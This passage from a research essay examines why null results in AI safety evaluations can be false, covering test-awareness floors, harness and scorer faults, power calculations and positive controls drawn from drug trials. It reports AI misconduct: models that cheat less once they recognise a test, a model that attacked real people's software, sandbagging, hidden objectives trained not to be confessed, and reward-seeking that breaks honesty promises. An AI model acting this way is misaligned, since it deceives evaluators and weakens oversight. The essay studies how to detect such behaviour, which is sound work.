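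Test awareness can also make an ineffective method look effective. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs where it doesn't recognise the test and never where it does. If a method leaves those rates unchanged but raises the share of runs in which the model recognises the test from 50% to 90%, measured misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2%, although the model is no safer in use.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a set of honeypots, which are tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model hardly ever cheated on most of them, and its average cheating rate was about 10%, against about 30% for the next best model. On a honeypot where it did cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the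 earlier Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that accidentally allowed it, which suggests that its near-zero scores on the honeypots overstate its honesty. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the experiment with the extra line used only one kind of task. If the result holds up, a researcher who tested an anti-cheating method on most of these honeypots would get a null result from Fable 5.2 whether or not the method worked.

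Awareness of being evaluated doesn't always make models look better, though. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and whether it then behaved better or worse depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gaps between evaluation and real use were largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

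These results are compatible, because the line peralice added gave away part of the benchmark's purpose by saying that it measured behaviour. A floor is therefore most likely when a model both recognises a test and works out what the test measures. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would respect in real use. Its misbehaviour rate would then be inflated in both arms, and a method that works in real use might not correct the misunderstanding.

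In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real, uninvolved people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought no real people would be affected.

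Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had detected that they were being evaluated. The rate of attacks would be low in either case.

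Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the investigator's findings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't tell how far to adjust a score from the prevalence of awareness alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

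Another way is to measure the behaviour again where the model has less reason to suspect a test, as Hsu and Arnesen did with real use. To check for a false null this way, researchers would need to test both versions of the model in both settings. Real use also has its own floor, because opportunities for serious harm are rare.

Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this may not stay reliable for long. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected. If a model's reasoning no longer mentions its suspicions, a floor score caused by test awareness will look the same as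 one caused by good behaviour.

### Floors that exaggerate an effect

A baseline at the floor can also make an intervention look far more useful than it is. Jin and colleagues used four levels of harness. The most basic gives the model only the benchmark's own prompt. The next adds a standard answer format, the third returns error messages and allows up to three retries, and the last asks the model to revise its work once. In one comparison across eight benchmarks, a richer harness raised the score by more than 40 points on three benchmarks and by at most 5.5 points on the other five.

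All three large gains were measured against baselines at the floor, so Jin and colleagues rescored the same runs with more lenient rules. For the two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and Hotpot Context, a response now counted if it contained the correct answer. For Amazon SOP, the new scorer was less strict about how the model filled in each field.

| Benchmark | Largest gain from a richer harness, original scoring | Lenient scoring |
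|---|---|---|
| Hotpot Context | 48.2 | 0.0 |
| Amazon SOP | 48.0 | 46.3 |
| SQuAD | 44.3 | 2.1 |

On SQuAD, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.0 in the basic harness and 85.4 once the harness specified an answer format. The original scorer accepts only an exact match, so a full sentence fails even if it contains the right name. In the basic harness, 96.1% of the responses from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, contained the correct answer. The richer harness mostly helped the models format their answers. On Amazon SOP, nearly all of the gain remained, which fits Jin and colleagues' explanation that the harness let agents retry failed steps.

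Lenient scoring counted 96.1% of Qwen3.5-9B's baseline answers on SQuAD as right, which left less than four points to gain, so a real improvement could barely have shown. The scorer had moved the baseline from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. The result for Hotpot Context is more convincing because the baseline left more room for improvement. Without a skill, GPT-5.6-sol's responses contained the correct answer in only 76.8% of cases on that benchmark.

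The same floor affects studies of prompts. An 18-word skill instructed Qwen3.5-9B to use only the supplied text and return the shortest phrase that answered the question. It raised the SQuAD score by 66.2 points in the basic harness and by 2.2 in the harness with error messages and retries, which already enforced short answers. Both figures are correct for their harness, and the larger gain is useful to someone whose software needs a short answer, but neither is good evidence that the skill improved the model's understanding of the text.

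An intervention can also push a model's score towards the floor by changing the format of its answers. When Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol a skill they had optimised for Qwen3.5-9B, the model's score on Hotpot Context fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. The correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, almost as often as before. The skill had led the model to fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the scorer marked wrong.

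## Null results in model research whose authors checked the instrument

A researcher who finds no effect can check what the instrument would have detected before drawing conclusions about the intervention. Zhang and colleagues did this in their ComtradeBench audit, as did the researchers in several other studies from 2026. In some cases the sample was too small, which a power calculation could show. In others the harness or analysis code was faulty, which the researchers discovered only by inspecting it.

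### A fall in refusals on ten prompts

Earlier studies had reported that self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own solutions to maths problems. One version of the training, called STaR, kept the solutions that reached the known answer, and the other kept those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts.

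On a test of ten harmful requests, the STaR model's refusal rate fell by ten points, equivalent to one request switching from refusal to compliance. This seemed to confirm the earlier reports, but three runs with 50 requests gave falls of 5, 1 and 0.5 points.

The majority-vote model's results were less consistent. Three runs on the same 50 prompts gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. The runs differed only in the random sampling of the model's replies. A researcher who ran the test once could have published either a safety finding or a null result.

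Xu and colleagues sampled four replies to each of 50 prompts, or 200 replies per test. Allowing for the similarity of replies to the same prompt raises the standard error from about 3.4 points to between 4.4 and 5.7. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was therefore 9 to 12 points, about the size of the change in question. The number of prompts needed rises with the inverse square of the change to be detected, so ten prompts could reliably detect only a change of about 25 points or more, and detecting a five-point fall would take about 240 prompts.

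The researchers therefore claim only that any change in refusals from self-training is smaller than about eleven points, not that self-training erodes refusals or that it is safe. Even that claim is slightly too strong, because a minimum detectable effect is not an upper limit on the true effect. If the true fall were eleven points, three independent runs with 80% power each would produce at most one significant result about 10% of the time. The majority-vote model's three falls average 4.5 points, which is compatible with a small real fall or none.

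The scorer counts a reply as a refusal only if a set phrase appears in its first 400 characters, a weakness that more prompts wouldn't fix. If training replaced blunt refusals with polite deflections, the scorer would report a loss of safety. If training taught the model to deflect requests it used to answer, the scorer would report no change. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check for deflections.

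### A length limit that hid the largest gain

For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained the model on solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. On 1,163 maths problems, they counted how many each trained model could no longer solve and how many it had learned to solve. The distilled model lost 1.1 problems for every one it gained, the worst ratio of the three methods.

The distilled model had picked up its teacher's wordy style. The share of its answers that hit the length limit, and so lost their final line, rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. Among the answers that finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, while STaR's rose from 65.5% to 70.2%.

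Counting only finished answers probably overstates the distilled model's accuracy, since easier problems tend to have shorter solutions. But on a separate set of 60 competition problems, distillation raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points even though the limit still cut off more than a third of the answers. So the improvement was real, and the harness had made the most effective method look like the most harmful one. Sampling more answers under the same limit would have made the researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion. They found the fault by logging how often answers hit the limit.

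Self-training seemed to add little new ability. The untrained model had failed ten of the competition problems in all 1,408 attempts at each. Xu and colleagues report that no self-training run raised the success rate on any of these problems above about 2.4%, the rate their test had 80% power to detect. They got this sensitivity by pooling eleven evaluations of the untrained model. With only one evaluation, a trained model would have needed seven correct answers in 128 attempts, rather than two, to show an improvement.

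However, the paper is inconsistent on this point. According to the text, no self-training run produced more than one correct answer on any of the ten problems, but one of the paper's tables records an improvement on one problem in each of two such runs. It is safer to conclude that self-training rarely helped with these problems than that it never did.

### Which part of a warning helps an agent

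*Outcome Monitors* tests a program that checks the results an agent gets from its tools. When a result looks wrong, the program adds a warning and a list of other tools the agent could try. With these additions, four models completed 90 of 320 tasks, up from 35.

The researchers then tested which part of the message helped. Naming the exact fault instead of giving a general caution lowered completion by 2.6 points, and attaching the warning to the faulty result instead of a later one raised it by 0.9 points. Neither difference was significant. According to their simulations, each comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 18 points or more, so they warn readers not to treat the null results as evidence that the versions work equally well.

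The caution is right, but the published confidence intervals suggest that these comparisons were more sensitive than the simulations imply. The 95% interval for the effect of the warning's timing runs from −4.4 to 6.1 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.7 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 7.5. The two arms probably differed on more tasks in the simulations than in the actual runs. Only 11 of the 114 pairs of runs had different outcomes, so the interval is approximate, but the data are still evidence against a timing effect much larger than six points.

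A minimum detectable effect is most useful before a study, for deciding whether to run it. Afterward, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain possible, because it uses the observed scatter.

Another comparison had a fault that a sample-size calculation would not have revealed. To learn whether warnings need to be targeted, the researchers attached the same general caution to every tool result. Completion rose by 14 points for one model and 21 for the other, which suggested that constant warnings work well. An audit then found that every caution also included a list of alternative tools. The model that gained more had turned first to a listed tool in nine of its fourteen newly completed tasks. In a new study, constant warnings without the list changed completion by 0.9 points, and restoring the list added 11.4.

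The researchers also tested the program on faults modelled on real incidents. In the first run, only 58% of the planted faults landed on the intended tool. They discarded that run, corrected the placement and started again, though they set the new plan after seeing the old results. In the repeat, the warnings made no difference to how many tasks were completed. One model completed 52 of 80 tasks both with and without them.

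That null result has several possible explanations besides useless warnings:

- The program flagged fewer than half of the planted faults, so in many runs the agent received no warning about the fault.
- Agents without warnings already completed about two-thirds of the tasks, which left limited room for improvement.
- The scorer often overlooked the damage. Without warnings, a corrupted value demonstrably reached a later tool call or the final answer in 27 runs, and 17 of those runs still passed.

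A warning that prevented the corruption in those 17 runs would have earned no credit. After all these checks, the study supports only the claim that the list of alternative tools accounts for the measurable gain in the controlled comparisons. It doesn't show that the other parts of the message are useless.

### Two explanations excluded and one left open

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, turned short accounts of five psychological theories into sets of equations, working half the time from connected prose and half the time from the same statements written as labelled instructions. Panossian then changed the inputs to the resulting 320 programs and measured whether the labelled format made the two models' programs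 respond more alike.

When one input changed at a time, the labelled format reduced the distance between the programs by 0.031 on a scale from −2 to 2 (p = 0.40). Panossian had decided in advance that a reduction had to be at least 0.15 to count as support.

Panossian then looked for faults that could have produced this null result. The measure is a ratio, so a divisor close to zero would have distorted it, but none occurred. The programs might also have failed to respond to the relevant inputs. A check for this failed in 60 of 64 audits, but the problem was concentrated in one theory, so Panossian ruled out a floor affecting the whole study. A third possible fault, poor matching of programs across the two models, remains open. In most blocks of the experiment, the matches were not sufficiently mutual or one-to-one.

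The evidence against a floor is weaker than the evidence against a faulty divisor. Exactly zero was the recorded response in 68% to 96% of cases, depending on the output, so the comparison relied on the minority of cases in which a program responded.

Panossian did not run a positive control and says the study therefore has no measured limit on what it could have detected. The published figures allow a rough estimate. A reduction of 0.031 with a one-sided p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 0.12. The error is this large because the experiment had only 16 independently randomised blocks. The study could therefore reliably detect only a reduction of about 0.30 or more, twice the size Panossian had specified. If the true reduction had been 0.15, the test would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding it significant. A rank-based version of the measure was more precise, but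 ranking also shrinks the differences, so a reduction of 0.15 was harder to reach on that version.

The rule for the verdict made a positive result even harder to get, because the hypothesis counted as supported only if all 27 criteria passed on both versions of the measure. When Panossian changed two inputs at once, the labelled format reduced the distance by 0.52 on the original measure (p = 0.001) but by only 0.07 on the ranked one (p = 0.03). The ranked figure missed the threshold, and other criteria failed too, so the verdict was again "not supported". Panossian reports the 0.52 alongside the verdict and doesn't claim that format has no effect, but a reader who saw only the verdict wouldn't know that the distance had changed.

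### An experiment stopped before it could mislead

The least wasteful time to find out that an instrument can't detect an effect is before the experiment. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared how strongly steering vectors affect models in ordinary chat and in an agent scaffold. The steering strength needed to produce half of the full effect (the half-effect strength) was lower in the scaffold for three models and higher for one. To test whether the scaffold's format caused these differences, Pinto planned to edit the format while keeping the task information fixed, and see whether the half-effect strength changed.

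Before running the experiment, Pinto did a preliminary check that required no text generation. The readout could not rank the planned edits in any of the six combinations of model family and readout tested. A separate analysis showed that the number of runs the budget allowed could not have reached the registered verdict anyway. The planning software blocked the experiment from launching, and the paper makes no claim about what causes the shifts. If Pinto had gone ahead, the result would most likely have been a null that gave no information about the scaffold.

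An earlier study had produced no estimate for three model families because their scores were at a floor or ceiling. Pinto used a wider range of steering strengths and got an estimate for every model and arm tested, and concluded that the choice of strengths, rather than the models, had caused the missing estimates.

Analysis code can also make some verdicts impossible to report. Pinto's preregistrations contained 299 rules that assigned a verdict to each possible result. A search of the code found four verdicts, from two rules in a completed study, that the program could not output whatever the data showed. Pinto has since written the missing code, but only after seeing the data.

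An early version of the search program was so lenient that it cleared all 40 verdicts then known to be unreachable. Pinto tested the stricter version on 170 verdicts that the code had definitely produced, and it recognised all of them. That test shows that the program doesn't raise false alarms, but the lenient version would have passed it too. A better test would include verdicts known to be unreachable.

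### What a power calculation can find

A power calculation could reveal about half of the faults in these studies, but someone had to inspect the instrument to find the rest.

| Study | Fault | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Too few refusal prompts | Power calculation |
| Xu and colleagues | A length limit that cut off correct answers | A log of unfinished answers |
| *Outcome Monitors* | Comparisons too small to establish equivalence | Power calculation |
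| *Outcome Monitors* | A list of tools inside a "general" warning | Reading the warnings |
| *Outcome Monitors* | Planted faults that hit the wrong tool | An audit of the runs |
| Panossian | Only 16 independent blocks | Power calculation |
| Panossian | Unreliable matching of programs | An audit of the matches |
| Pinto | A verdict out of reach with the affordable runs | Power calculation |
| Pinto | A readout unable to rank the edits | A preliminary check |
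| Pinto | Verdicts that the code couldn't output | A search of the code |

A power calculation is reliable only if it accounts for the main sources of noise. When Xu and colleagues resampled the maths problems, the majority-vote method's ratio of lost to gained problems had a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.79. When they repeated the training with different random seeds, the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53. A power calculation that included only the variation from problems would have missed most of the uncertainty about the method.

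Some noise is hard to predict. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on 200 problems, with settings that should have made its answers identical. The verdict still changed on 15 problems, where a formula that assumed identical answers would have predicted no changes. In a follow-up comparison, sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut the number of changes from 16 to four, so most of the noise came from how the server grouped requests.

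Simulating the whole analysis can reveal faults that the standard formula misses. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that looks for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark's public questions by comparing its results on those questions with its results on other versions of them. The audit detected a simulated ten-point advantage at least 95% of the time with 200 questions, but never with 100. Halving a sample normally raises the minimum detectable effect by a factor of only 1.4, but below 200 questions a safeguard in the analysis switched to a fixed interval of 27 points either side, regardless of the data. The researchers therefore planned a larger audit.

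Other faults appear only when someone reads the transcripts and sees that the label doesn't fit the behaviour. Suppose a test of scheming, meaning the pursuit of goals that a model hides from its developers, counts only secret sabotage. A model that openly objects to a harmful plan gets the same score as one that ignores the plan, so if training taught a model to object, the sabotage rate could stay at zero. A scorer may also record misconduct that never happened if it checks a file before the model has finished writing it.

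Reading a few transcripts works best for finding common faults. A reader of ten randomly chosen transcripts will almost certainly see a fault that affects half of the runs, but has a 60% chance of missing one that affects 5%.

Inspection also gives researchers room to explain away results they dislike. Someone who hoped for an effect may search a harness until they find a fault, and would probably have searched less after a positive result. The best protection is to decide on the checks in advance and apply them whatever the result. If a fault is found only afterwards, a new run with the fault corrected is better evidence than an argument about the old one. *Outcome Monitors* took this approach, removing the list of tools from the warnings and fixing its predictions before the new study.

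### How common false nulls are

Like the harness experiments, these studies are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often null results in AI safety are false. They may understate the problem if researchers who check their own instruments build better harnesses than most, or overstate it if those researchers write about their checks mainly when they find a fault.

No published audit appears to have counted how often safety papers with null results report what size of effect they could have detected. The closest work, *Frontier Lag* (2026), instead examines how outdated or weak the models tested in academic AI evaluations were, whether the papers disclosed how they drew out the models' abilities, and how broadly they framed their conclusions.

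*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a plan to check claims that shrinking a model to make it cheaper leaves its performance intact. For each claim, the plan compares the reported number of test questions with the number needed to establish equivalence within two percentage points, or within the claim's own margin if it states one. It classes claims with too few questions as "underpowered", not as false. If compression changes one answer in ten from right to wrong or wrong to right, in equal numbers, a test needs about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within two points. A 500-question benchmark could establish equivalence only within about four points.

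An audit like this would be easier if papers reported the necessary figures. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes justifying the sample size and stating which effects the evaluation could detect. Kaur proposes a stricter template for safety tests that find no harm. Evaluators would have to report the number of independent trials, what counts as a trial, and a minimum detectable effect chosen beforehand. If a harm is too rare to test at a feasible scale, they would have to declare that finding no harm can't establish safety, and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur also mentions a separately developed audit that may fill part of this gap.

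These figures would reveal underpowered studies but not harnesses that can't detect the effect being tested, like the one in the ComtradeBench stress test. Auditors would also have to check, for each null result, whether the behaviour in question could have changed the score.

Even a complete audit of sensitivity wouldn't give the share of null results that are false, because that also depends on how many of the tested interventions work. If a fraction w of them work and the significance level is 5%, then

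share of nulls that are false = w(1 − power) ÷ (w(1 − power) + 0.95(1 − w))

For a blind harness, the "power" in the formula is 0.05, the test's false-alarm rate.

| Share of interventions that work | Power of 80% | Power of 30% | Blind harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 42% | 50% |
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 10% |

If a harness cannot detect an intervention's effect, the share of null results that are false equals the share of interventions that work, so the researcher learns nothing from a null result. With 80% power, a null result is informative in both rows, but it is false eight times as often in the first row as in the second. Nobody knows which row better describes safety research. To find out how common false nulls are, researchers would have to repeat a random sample of the experiments behind published null results, using instruments already shown to detect the effects in question.

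## Testing a harness with changes of known size

An experimenter can check whether a harness detects effects by testing it on a change of known size. Unless the score moves as expected, a later null result is evidence only about the harness, not about the intervention. Drug regulators have recommended similar checks for more than twenty years, and much of their reasoning also applies to testing models.

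### Negative trials and failed trials

The US Food and Drug Administration's guideline *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) gives two possible explanations for a trial in which a new drug does no better than placebo. Either the drug doesn't work, or the trial lacked assay sensitivity and couldn't have shown that it does. Finding a difference demonstrates that a trial is sensitive, but when there is no difference, researchers need other evidence of its sensitivity.

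The most direct evidence comes from a third group of patients, who take a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats placebo and the new one doesn't, researchers call the trial negative, and the result counts against the new drug. If neither drug beats placebo, they call the trial failed and learn little about the new drug. *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* (Campbell, Gilron and colleagues, 2019) describes the same use of a proven painkiller in early trials of new ones.

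Whether a trial failed can depend on which score is used. The trial of fluoxetine and paroxetine had assay sensitivity on depressed mood but not on the total Hamilton score.

The known drug has to work reliably under the conditions of the trial. Pater (2004), in *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, cites ondansetron, which prevents nausea but showed no effect in many placebo-controlled trials. The share of patients who suffered nausea and vomiting in those trials ranged from 10% to 96%, and a drug can prevent few cases in a trial where few patients would get sick without it.

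The FDA guideline also lists ways that the conduct of a trial can hide a real effect, and most have a counterpart in a harness. Patients may not take the drug, just as an intervention may not reach the model. They may take another medicine with the same effect, just as a scaffold may already retry the failed requests that the intervention is meant to handle. Or they may have recovered without the drug, just as the model may already pass the tasks without the intervention.

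A sloppy trial makes treatments look alike, so researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to avoid such faults than researchers who hope to find one. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one is hoping to find no difference. Outsiders therefore have more reason to ask that developer for a positive control, a condition with a known effect that shows the study could have detected one.

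### A drug that lengthens the QT interval

Heart-rhythm studies show how this works when researchers hope to find no effect. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of the signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract to the end of their electrical recovery. Some drugs lengthen it, which can lead to a fatal heart-rhythm disturbance. *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development* (Lester, Paglialunga and Johnson, 2019) traces regulators' concern to drug withdrawals such as that of the antihistamine terfenadine in 1997. Regulators now expect makers of almost all new drugs to test for this effect.

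Regulators worry about an average increase of about 5 milliseconds in the QT interval, which is easy to miss because a person's interval can vary by more than 20 milliseconds within a ten-second recording. Doctors also misread ECGs. In a study that Lester and colleagues cite, 96% of QT specialists correctly sorted four ECGs into normal and long, compared with 62% of arrhythmia specialists and fewer than 42% of other doctors.

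Many studies of whether a drug lengthens the heart's QT interval include a positive control, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin, which lengthens the interval by a known amount. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) sets two conditions. The lower end of the control's one-sided 95% confidence interval must be above zero, which shows that the study can detect a lengthening at all. The study must also be able to detect a lengthening of about 5 milliseconds. Researchers can show this with a control whose lower confidence limit exceeds 5 milliseconds, or with one whose effect is close to 5 milliseconds.

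Suppose a new drug lengthens the interval by an average of 1 millisecond, with an upper limit of 4. This is good evidence of safety if moxifloxacin lengthens the interval by 11 milliseconds in the same study, with a lower limit of 8. It is very weak evidence if moxifloxacin lengthens the interval by only 2, with a lower limit of −1.

A control can also be too strong. A study that detects a lengthening of 20 milliseconds may still miss one of 5 milliseconds, so the FDA suggests examining the control at times when its effect is well below the peak. The agency also expects the control's effect to be close to its usual size, because a smaller effect suggests that the study underestimates lengthening in general.

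Positive controls have also let researchers change instruments. The FDA notes that continuous recorders replaced older ECG machines in these studies without formal validation because they performed well in studies with a positive control. Training material from ICH, the international council that harmonises drug rules, lists moxifloxacin as the positive control in a laboratory test too. Evaluators who replace a judge model could similarly check the new one by having it rescore a known change.

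### When regulators waive the control

The FDA doesn't require a separate positive control if researchers have measured the new drug's effect well above the highest exposure patients are likely to reach, commonly at twice that level. A drug that doesn't lengthen the QT interval at that exposure is unlikely to do so at ordinary doses. If safety or another good reason rules out such high doses, laboratory and animal studies that show low risk can replace the control, provided the trial reached the highest expected exposure. In slides about an earlier revision, the FDA estimated that about a third of QT studies take this general approach, but that only about 40% of those reach double the exposure.

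Without either a positive control or the supporting studies, the FDA is reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect. But if the upper limit of the 90% confidence interval is below 10 milliseconds, it accepts the weaker conclusion that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds. In practice, this margin allows for a study that detects only half of the real effect.

The waiver applies only partly to harnesses. A researcher can double the strength of a steering vector or the amount of training, and the larger effect will be easier to detect with a coarse score. But if the harness's design prevents it from registering the effect, the score will stay flat at any strength. Heart researchers can rely on high doses because earlier studies have shown that ECG readings register a lengthened interval. A new harness has no such record, and an old one may lose its record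 when someone changes the scaffold, the scorer or the baseline model. Similarly, the FDA's 2001 guideline accepts past evidence of sensitivity only for trials of a similar design.

### Delivery, forged work and fixed policies

Before any experiment, the most basic check on a harness is to confirm that the intervention reaches the model. Pater warns that counting leftover pills greatly overestimates how well patients follow their treatment. People who experiment on models can usually do better, because they can log everything the model receives. For a prompt, they can search for the text in the input to every model call, including calls that the scaffold makes on its own. For a steering vector, they can record the activations. If the intervention reaches only 60% of runs, the average effect shrinks to 60% of its size, and the experiment needs 2.8 times as many runs to detect it.

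Training is harder to check, because a model may have learned something without using it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained models on invented documents to give them new beliefs. In early experiments the models reliably stated the beliefs when asked directly, but often didn't recall them during a task. Recall stayed low in some test environments even after the researchers changed the training to make the beliefs more prominent. Asking the models directly, with no other check, would have overstated how well the training had delivered the beliefs.

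The next check is to submit work of known quality to the scorer. Correct work should score high, and empty or forged work should score low. Zhang and colleagues exposed the fault in ComtradeBench's scorer this way. Another useful test is correct work with one error of the kind the intervention should prevent, because a scorer that separates perfect work from an empty file may still give the same score whether or not that error is present. Submitting correct work in an unusual format will show whether the scorer rejects valid answers.

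The third check replaces the model with scripts that follow fixed policies, such as always or never retrying a failed request. If the script that always retries scores 0.80 and the one that never retries scores 0.76, then training that only changes how often a model retries should change the score by at most 0.04.

Training might also improve the model's judgement about when to act, so testing with constant policies isn't enough. Suppose half of the requests to a customer-service agent lack a necessary detail, and the agent succeeds on those only if it asks for the detail and on the rest only if it answers directly. Scripts that always ask or never ask will each score 50%, while a script that asks only when the detail is missing will score 100%. Someone who tried only the constant policies could wrongly conclude that asking has no effect on the score.

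### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test the whole chain at once by training a model to behave in a particular way and checking whether the harness detects it. They first have to confirm by other means that the behaviour is there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a contest in detecting models that deliberately underperform, did this with passwords. Each underperforming model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given its password, and the difference had to be statistically significant and replicable. This showed that the model had kept the ability it was hiding. The contest also allowed harmless models built to provoke false alarms.

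In a contest run by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams of human auditors detected a model's hidden objective of exploiting its reward system. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this test in *AuditBench* to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or hostility to AI regulation. They confirmed that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did, and trained the models not to confess. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour.

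The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Steering the target model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model reported faults it didn't have.

Success depended heavily on which behaviour the researchers had planted:

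| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with added transcripts from an automated audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users even when they are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

Testing with only one planted behaviour would have made the transcripts look either very useful or harmful, depending on the behaviour. A positive control therefore supports a null result only for behaviour similar to the control.

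The method of planting also affected the investigator's success rate. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2%.

AuditBench's main measure doesn't count false alarms. The investigator makes ten predictions about each model and succeeds if any of them is right, so its false-alarm rate on harmless models is unknown. The sandbagging contest included harmless models, which is the better design for anyone who wants to know how far to trust a finding of "nothing wrong".

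### Planted beliefs about a grader

Højmark and colleagues tested a measure of reward-seeking on models with known goals before relying on it, and the first version of the measure failed. Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards. It is hard to observe because a grader usually rewards what users and developers want anyway.

In the first version, the researchers started with models that they had trained to please one particular authority. They trained these models further on documents describing an authority's taste in programming style, for example that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop. They then measured how far each model's style shifted when the documents were about the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described.

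The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Without the models of known type, a researcher could have reported that the grader has no special influence on a model, even though the measure would have given the same result for a model that cared only about its grader.

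The second version sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a style and users want its opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the first copy uses the style that its grader wants, and p₂ is how often the second copy uses that style, which its own grader doesn't want. Log-odds make effects comparable near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts the same as one from 90% to 93.1%. On short Python tasks, this version identified the right authority for all three kinds of trained model.

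Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In the test, the model could finish a task by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

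In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Comparing two trained copies with opposite beliefs largely removes this side effect, which a comparison between one trained copy and the untouched model would have mixed with the effect of the belief.

The validation shows that the method can tell strong preferences apart, but not how weak a preference it can detect, because the models of known type had learned to please their authority broadly and strongly. In environments where models seldom recalled the planted belief, a small gap could also result from their failure to recall it.

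### Changes in content and changes in framing

A good measure should respond to the change of interest and ignore irrelevant ones. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for both. They had language models play people with assigned personalities or mental-health problems, and compared standard questionnaires with projective tests. In the projective tests, the model describes inkblots, tells stories about pictures and completes sentences. Other language models then interpreted the answers.

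For the irrelevant change, the researchers told the simulated person that the assessment was part of a job interview or a confidential counselling session. Of the answers that changed on the questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, 71% moved in the healthier direction in the interview and 88% did in the counselling session. For the relevant change, they placed a supportive counselling conversation before the assessment, which should lower depression. On a scale from 0 to 3, the depression level changed by 0.80 on average with the projective tests and by 0.08 with the questionnaire.

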